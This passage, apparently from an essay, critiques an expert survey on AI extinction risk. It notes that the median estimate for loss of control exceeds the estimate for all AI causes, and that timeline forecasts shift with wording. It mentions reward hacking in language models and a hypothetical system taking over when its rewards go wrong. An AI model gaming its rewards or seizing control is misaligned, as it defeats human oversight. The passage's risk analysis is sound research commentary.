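| Future advances in AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways that advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so the contradiction doesn't mean that any one person gave inconsistent answers. But if a change of wording can double the median, neither figure is precise enough to divide into shares. Forecasts of when machines would outperform people at everything were just as sensitive to wording. The date with a 50% chance was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a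 given probability, and 34 years away when they estimated the probability for a given year.

These opinions are also three years old. They predate most of the experiments on reward hacking in language models and the incidents of 2026, and researchers had already brought their forecasts forward by between 13 and 48 years in the fourteen months before the survey. The results show that concern about flawed objectives was common among people who build AI, not just in Yudkowsky's circle, but they can't show that the concern is correct. Researchers who train neural networks get good evidence about how often rewards go wrong, but nobody has yet had experience with a system that could take over if its rewards went wrong.
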